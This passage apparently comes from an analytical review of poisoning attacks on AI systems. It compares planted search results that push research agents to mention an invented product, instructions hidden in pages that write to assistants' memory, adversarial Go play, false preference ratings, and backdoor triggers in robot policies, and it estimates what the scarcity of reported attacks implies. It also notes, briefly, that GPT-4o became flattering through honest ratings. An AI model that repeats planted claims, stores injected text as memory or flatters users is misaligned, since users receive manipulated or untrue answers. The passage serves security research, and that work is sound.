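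The researchers tested the attack on three open systems. They altered search results before the agent received them, so no false text reached the real web. When the search returned the altered page, adding as few as 13 words to that one result made agents mention an invented product in 38–51% of reports. The search returned the altered page in 57–76% of runs. Multiplying the two ranges gives an overall rate of about 22–39%. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the rate for all reports, but that figure seems to exclude the runs in which the agent never received the text.

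Filtering the output helped little. Zhang and colleagues found that a poisoned report was more similar to a clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. This is limited evidence, because reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. Still, a sentence or two of advertising in a long report would be hard to find by comparing texts. Excluding all pages that the public can edit stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

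The researchers didn't attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents, because that would have meant publishing the false text. About 12% of the sources that Google's agent cited were pages with user-written content, so it is at least somewhat exposed. After an early version of the paper became public, several online communities reported that people were already posting text to influence AI answers. One of them, a forum about medical supplements, changed its moderation as a result. These reports are evidence of real attempts, but they don't measure how often assistants repeated the claims.

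Reading can become a form of learning if an assistant saves what it reads. Microsoft lists instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages as another way to write to memory. If an assistant stores a false claim from a planted page instead of just quoting it once, it may repeat the claim long after the page is gone.

### How the assumptions compare

The experiments differ from deployed products in several ways, and the differences aren't the same for every kind of attack.

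| Attack family | Access needed | Control of the channel | Victims tested | Speed of updates | Filtering in the tests | Strongest evidence outside a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered observations | Usually the victim's weights | Every input value, often at every step | Atari agents and simulated robots | None, as the victim is frozen | Denoising and detection in some tests | None from these experiments |
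| Adversarial opponents | Many practice games and, for Go, the network's outputs | Legal moves only | Simulated robots and full-strength Go programs | None during the attack | None, as every move is legal | A person beat a public KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games |
| False rewards | The reward records, or a large share of the users | Often every reward | Bandits and small simulated tasks | After each step or episode | Robust averaging in some tests | Fake visits to live recommenders |
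| Hidden triggers | The simulator, training software or data | Chosen steps during training | Small policies for games and robots | During training only | Backdoor removal on Atari; control software on one robot | Physical robots in laboratories |
| False ratings of language models | An ordinary account or an annotator's job | Prompts and votes, up to half of the data | Mostly open models with about 7 billion parameters | One round of training | None in the main tests | None by attackers; honest ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery |
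| Poisoned memory and skills | An ordinary account, or write access to shared records | From a few per cent of the records to half | Small and large models in research software | After a session or a batch of tasks | Limited, and switched off in one study | Attempts to write to users' memories, with unknown success |

The adversarial policies for Go carry over to deployed systems with the fewest caveats. The victim was the real program at full strength, and a human attacker could use the same moves as any other player. The fake visits to recommenders come next, because the researchers attacked real sites with the same access as any visitor.

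For false ratings, the biggest unknown is probably filtering. An attacker can open an account and vote, but only the company knows which votes it keeps. Model size may matter less, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Faster updates could make the attack easier or harder. Hillel and colleagues trained once on a fixed set of ratings, which is closer to the occasional release of a chat model than to Cursor's updates every few hours.

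Researchers tested the memory attacks on stronger models than the rating attacks, including some from the same model families that companies sell. But they had to invent the surrounding system, including the other users, their requests and the rules for what to save. Those rules made a large difference, since the same attacks worked well on some skill-writing systems and failed on others. We therefore can't infer from a test on GPT-5.5 in research software what would happen with the same model in a commercial assistant.

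Planted triggers have worked on physical robots, but the researchers controlled both the training and the test. It is still unknown whether an attacker could get a company to use a poisoned simulator or poisoned software. That depends on how the company chooses its suppliers, which none of the robot experiments examined.

### What silence can mean

There are few public reports of successful poisoning through users, but their scarcity is informative only if a real attack would probably have become public. If r is the probability that we would have heard about an attack, hearing nothing multiplies the odds that one happened by 1 − r. Even odds fall to 1 to 10 if r is 0.9, but only to 9 to 10 if r is 0.1.

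Some attacks are likely to be reported when they occur. Anyone can play against public Go bots, and people who find a winning trick like to show it to others, which is how the KataGo attack spread to other players and programs. If similar tricks were easy to find by chance, players would probably have reported one before the researchers did.

For false ratings, r is probably low. A successful attack would produce a slightly wrong answer on an obscure subject, which a user would take for an ordinary mistake. Only the company could connect the answer to a group of suspicious accounts, and it would have little reason to publish what it found. Google revealed the attempts on Gmail's filter, but not how well they worked, and Microsoft never explained Tay's vulnerability. The links aimed at assistants' memory came to light because a security company could search emails for them, but outsiders can't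 search a company's stored ratings.

A company could also own a poisoned robot with a hidden trigger and not know it. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that none have happened, since companies may be keeping them secret or may not know about them.

Difficulty better explains the lack of reported attacks that alter each frame an agent observes, because anyone with the access these attacks require could usually take over the agent's controls instead. Similarly, an intruder who can edit a recommender's click log may have more profitable things to steal or change.

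Attackers may also leave ratings alone because other methods are easier. A marketer who wants a chatbot to recommend a product could open dozens of accounts, get the chatbot to praise the product, upvote the praise, and wait months to see whether the next version had changed. The marketer could instead post one comment on a popular forum and check the chatbot's answers as soon as the search engine has indexed it. Spammers did attack a system through its feedback button, but they had a strong financial motive and no comparable shortcut. If companies get better at blocking planted pages and memory links, attacks on ratings could become more attractive.
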